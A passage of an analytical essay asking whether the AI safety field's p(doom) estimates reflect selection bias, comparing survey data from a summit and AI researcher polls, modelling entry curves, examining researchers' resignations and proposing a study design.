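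The guest list matters more. In the comments under the results, one reader complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared the outlook of a few effective altruist institutions. He guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another reader listed five groups outside that circle, including MIRI, academic machine learning and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. An attendee replied that two or three of the five were "decently" represented. The organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views but thought the critics overstated the effect.

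We would expect many of the most pessimistic people to be at MIRI and Pause AI, and with only 59 answers, a few more of them would change the results. If the five MIRI researchers who answered the 2021 survey had also attended and given the same estimates, which ranged from 66% to 98%, the average would have risen from 34.1% to 37.7%, and the share of answers at 70% or more from 15% to 20%. A small share of high estimates can therefore reflect who was invited as well as who joined the field.

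The answers about priorities are slight evidence against a futility effect. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, but almost all of that lean came from people who expected artificial general intelligence after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more, and they also tended to put the risk higher. If high risk estimates made people think such work was hopeless, we would expect people with those estimates to favour spending less. However, the correlation between expected arrival dates and risk was weak (−0.25), and everyone in the sample had already chosen to work on AI safety.

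### Dividing the field by the population

The entry curve at any risk estimate is the number of entrants who hold that estimate divided by the number of potential entrants who hold it. Using shares of each group instead of numbers gives a relative entry rate, where 1 means that people with that estimate are as likely to enter as the average potential entrant and 3 means they are three times as likely. Relative rates are enough because only the shape of the curve affects selection bias.

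The best figures for the population come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. As the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Across three versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment, 1,489 people gave an average of 18.2%. Just over half (51%) answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. A quarter answered 1% or less, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

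The comparison is clearest among the lowest estimates. If people were equally likely to enter the field whatever their estimate of doom, about 15 of the 59 Summit respondents should have answered 1% or less, but none did.

Kauk calculated that the middle 90% of answers to the 2023 survey ended at 70%, so roughly one researcher in twenty answered 70% or more. The next table combines the two surveys. It assumes that 30 of the 59 Summit respondents answered 25% or more, the smallest number that a median of 25% allows.

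| Risk estimate | AI researchers | Summit respondents | Relative entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 74% | 49% | 0.7 |
| 25% to 69% | 21% | 36% | 1.7 |
| 70% or more | 5% | 15% | 3.1 |

Taken at face value, the field's numbers show entry still rising at the top. People who put the chance of AI doom at 70% or more are 1.8 times as likely to enter as people who put it between 25% and 69%. Assuming typical estimates of 85% and 40% in those two groups (a guess), the ratio would be 2.1 if entry were proportional to the estimate p, and 0.5 if it were proportional to p(1−p). The observed ratio is much closer to 2.1, which favours the view that more worry always means more entry.

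However, the last row is based on nine people. Even if the population shares were right, sampling error would allow a ratio from about 0.8 to 3.9. The shares are also doubtful, particularly the 5%. If 8% of potential entrants put the chance of doom at 70% or more, the two groups would be about equally likely to enter. If 10% did, the pessimists would be about 30% less likely to enter. Surveys rarely reach these people, and an error of a few points in their share of the population is enough to turn a rising curve into a level or falling one.

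Surveys of AI researchers don't settle how large that share is. AI Impacts asks people to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI that can outperform humans at every task. The share who gave at least 50% to the worst outcome, such as extinction, rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). In the 2023 survey, which many more researchers answered, only one in ten gave it at least 25%. Wording also matters. In that survey, researchers' average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment was 16.2% for any time, 14.4% for the next 100 years, and 19.4% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause.

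Other panels are less suitable. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 Cybernews survey in which more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. That is close to the AI Impacts result, but a sample of 103 would contain only about five people at 70% or more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts, who thought 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Its examples of a catastrophe include a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so someone could expect one and still think extinction very unlikely.

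A bigger problem is that AI researchers may be the wrong population. Many people in AI safety came from philosophy, policy or effective altruism, and the AI researchers who might join are probably more worried than their colleagues. The audience that Kestin and Soares polled at Harvard might be closer to the people recruiters reach. Its average estimate before the talk was 50.5%.

The Summit's average is about 16 points above the AI researchers' average in December 2024 and about 16 points below the Harvard audience's, so the sign of the gap depends on the comparison population. Neither gap is a good estimate of selection bias, because neither population is clearly the right one to compare with. But someone could pick the first gap to argue that the field exaggerates the danger, or the second to argue that it attracts only the calmer part of a worried public.

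### Different entry curves, the same field

Another approach is to assume a population and see which view's predicted field matches the Summit. The invented population of 1,000 used earlier seems promising because its average estimate, 18.0%, is so close to the AI researchers'. Here are the fields it produces if everyone at 10% or more enters and if people instead enter in proportion to p(1−p).

| | Mean | Median | Middle half | Standard deviation | Share at 70% or more |
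|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit respondents | 34.1% | 25% | 14–50% | 24.2 points | 15% |
| Everyone at 10% or more enters | 36.6% | 25% | 10–50% | 27.6 points | 20% |
| Entry in proportion to p(1−p) | 33.0% | 25% | 10–50% | 24.7 points | 14% |

Both predictions match the Summit's figures well. The inverted U is slightly closer, but the average of 59 answers this varied could easily be off by three points, and both predictions are within that margin. The cut-off predicts 12 people at 70% or more and the inverted U predicts eight, while the Summit had nine. Even if we knew the population exactly, we would need about 270 respondents to distinguish reliably between the two predicted shares, 20% and 14%. Adding the five MIRI researchers to the Summit would also bring its figures close to the cut-off row.

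People at the extreme top would be more informative. Under the cut-off, about two of the 59 should have been at 99%, and the chance that none would be is only 14%, compared with 90% under the inverted U. The absence of anyone above 95% therefore favours the inverted U by between six and seven to one, if we trust the invented population and the guest list. If one more person who shares Yampolskiy's estimate had been invited, the evidence would have favoured the cut-off instead.

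The resemblance is also no evidence that the invented population is realistic, because quite different populations would match equally well. Suppose we remove 1% of the people who put the risk at 1%, half of those at 50%, 90% of those at 90%, and so on. The population's average estimate falls from 18.0% to 10.4%. If people then enter the field in proportion to p, their estimate of the risk, the field has exactly the same mix of beliefs as the one in the last row of the table.

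This happens because the field depends on the product p(1−p), which is the same whether the factor of 1−p describes people's decisions or the population. Most pessimists in the original population stay out, whereas the calmer population has few pessimists, but they are the most likely to join. We can't tell from the surveys which population is closer to the truth, because their averages range from 9% to 20.5% depending on the year and the question.

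Statisticians call this an identification problem. Any entry curve that is above zero everywhere is consistent with the observed field, because dividing the number of entrants at each estimate by the curve gives a population that would have produced that field. The Summit's results can therefore rule out only a curve that is zero somewhere. For example, at least one leader put the risk at 95%, so it can't be true that nobody above 90% ever enters, unless that leader became so pessimistic after joining.

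### People who left

The field could also have few people who are nearly certain of doom because they leave sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people who put the chance of doom at 50% and ten who put it at 99% enter each year, but the first group stay for eight years and the second for two. The field will eventually have 80 members at 50% and 20 at 99%, although equal numbers enter. Futility might do more to shorten careers than to prevent them, so the reasons people give for leaving are worth examining.

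Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted the most attention. One of his posts announcing it had 24.1 million views by the time Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Los Angeles Times's *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he said both companies were playing down the power of what they were building. He resigned in protest at his employers' conduct, and his first step after leaving was to warn the public. Someone who thought nothing could change the outcome would have little reason to do that.

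Coxon hadn't been doing safety work either, so his resignation took a worried person out of AI development rather than AI safety. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which companies make models more capable by training them on enormous amounts of data.

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. In January 2025, he announced on X that he had left the previous November. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development and thought that no company had a solution to alignment. He also wrote that the faster companies raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time, which implies that slowing down would help. Adler took a break and asked his readers which ideas in safety and policy people were neglecting. Like MIRI, he then changed the kind of work he did, and began writing about AI safety independently.

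In the same announcement, Adler wondered whether humanity would last long enough to make his plans for a family and retirement worthwhile. So he felt that time was short, which might lead a pessimist to leave the field, but he carried on anyway.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, is the closest example of someone leaving the field. In February 2026 he published a resignation letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. He was also grateful for the work he had been able to do, including on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He seems to have left because he wanted to live differently, not because he thought the work was useless. His plan resembles what C. S. Lewis recommended, but his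 reasons don't depend on a high estimate of doom, and he didn't give one in the letter.

None of the three said that their work was futile or gave an estimate near 100%, so their cases are weak evidence about people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Public resignations are also a poor place to look for futility. People who leave in protest want others to know why, but we would probably not hear about people who lost hope, because they can take another job without explaining themselves.

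Some people who stay have explained why in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. It spoke to current and former staff of the largest AI companies, and the Czech technology site SMARTmania describes the results in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. This fits almost exactly with the view that people enter where they expect to make a difference. Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote about playing to your outs, had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, so he too moved to where he thought he could do more.

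Higher estimates don't seem to have driven everyone away. The 2026 essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites two such estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams, of OpenAI, reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition means he thinks governments and companies could still change the outcome.

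These are the people most willing to talk. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and it says that most of those who agreed had something to say and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Nanda may also be unusual in making his job depend on its results. Someone who stays for the salary, or out of loyalty to colleagues, is less likely to say so on camera.

### A study that could decide

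A better study would start with people who might join the field and ask each of them three questions. How likely is catastrophe, given the work that others will do anyway? How much of that risk could a much larger effort remove? How much difference would their own work make? The researchers would then record who enters, who declines and who later leaves.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which described the alignment problem to respondents, more than half thought it was very important or among the most important problems in the field, and more than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think that working on it now was more valuable than working on something else. This suggests that people can take a danger seriously without thinking that working on it is a good use of their time.

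Few people could say how much their career would reduce the odds of doom. Researchers could instead ask respondents how many people like themselves would have to work for ten years to lower the risk by one percentage point. Someone who answers "a thousand" expects each person to have a far larger effect than someone who answers "a million" does, and someone who answers "no number would be enough" thinks the work is futile.

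The next table shows the chance of entry that each view predicts for four kinds of people. The percentages are invented.

| | 50% risk, small effect | 50% risk, large effect | 95% risk, small effect | 95% risk, large effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More worry always means more entry | 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| People enter where they expect to make a difference | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Near-certain doom is no reason to stop | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

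In the second row, people's risk estimates make no difference to whether they enter the field once we know how much effect they expect to have. If that view is right, entry falls among people with the highest estimates only because more of them expect to have little effect. A survey that measured only p(doom) might find this fall but couldn't explain it, and it would find no fall if the pessimists in its sample were hopeful about their own work.

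Researchers would need to ask these questions before people decide whether to join the field. Members may have raised or lowered their estimates since joining, as the Harvard audience did in an hour. People who turned down a job because of the salary might say afterwards, and sincerely believe, that the work was hopeless. The best time to ask might be during an introductory course or at a public talk, when people know enough to have an opinion but haven't yet committed themselves. Applicants for safety jobs are easier to find, but anyone put off by futility won't have applied.

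People near the top of the scale would be hard to find in large numbers. If one in ten people at 50% enters the field and only one in fifty at 95% does, a study would need about 140 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Only about one AI researcher in twenty was at 70% or more in 2023, and fewer must have been at 95%. A similar survey would need at least 2,800 replies to include 140 people at 95%, more than twice as many as the general question received. It would be cheaper to recruit where worried people gather, at talks like the one at Harvard.

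Researchers could also compare people who recently entered the field with people who took the same introductory course but did not enter. If 4% of the entrants and 10% of the others had put the risk at 95% or more before deciding whether to enter, the odds of entering would be about three-eighths as high for people that pessimistic as for everyone else. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many potential entrants there are.

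People who leave should answer the same questions again. If someone still puts the risk at 60% but now thinks that no number of people like them could change it, they probably left because the work seemed futile. If they still expect their work to matter but object to what their employer is doing with it, they are leaving in protest and may well take another job in the field.
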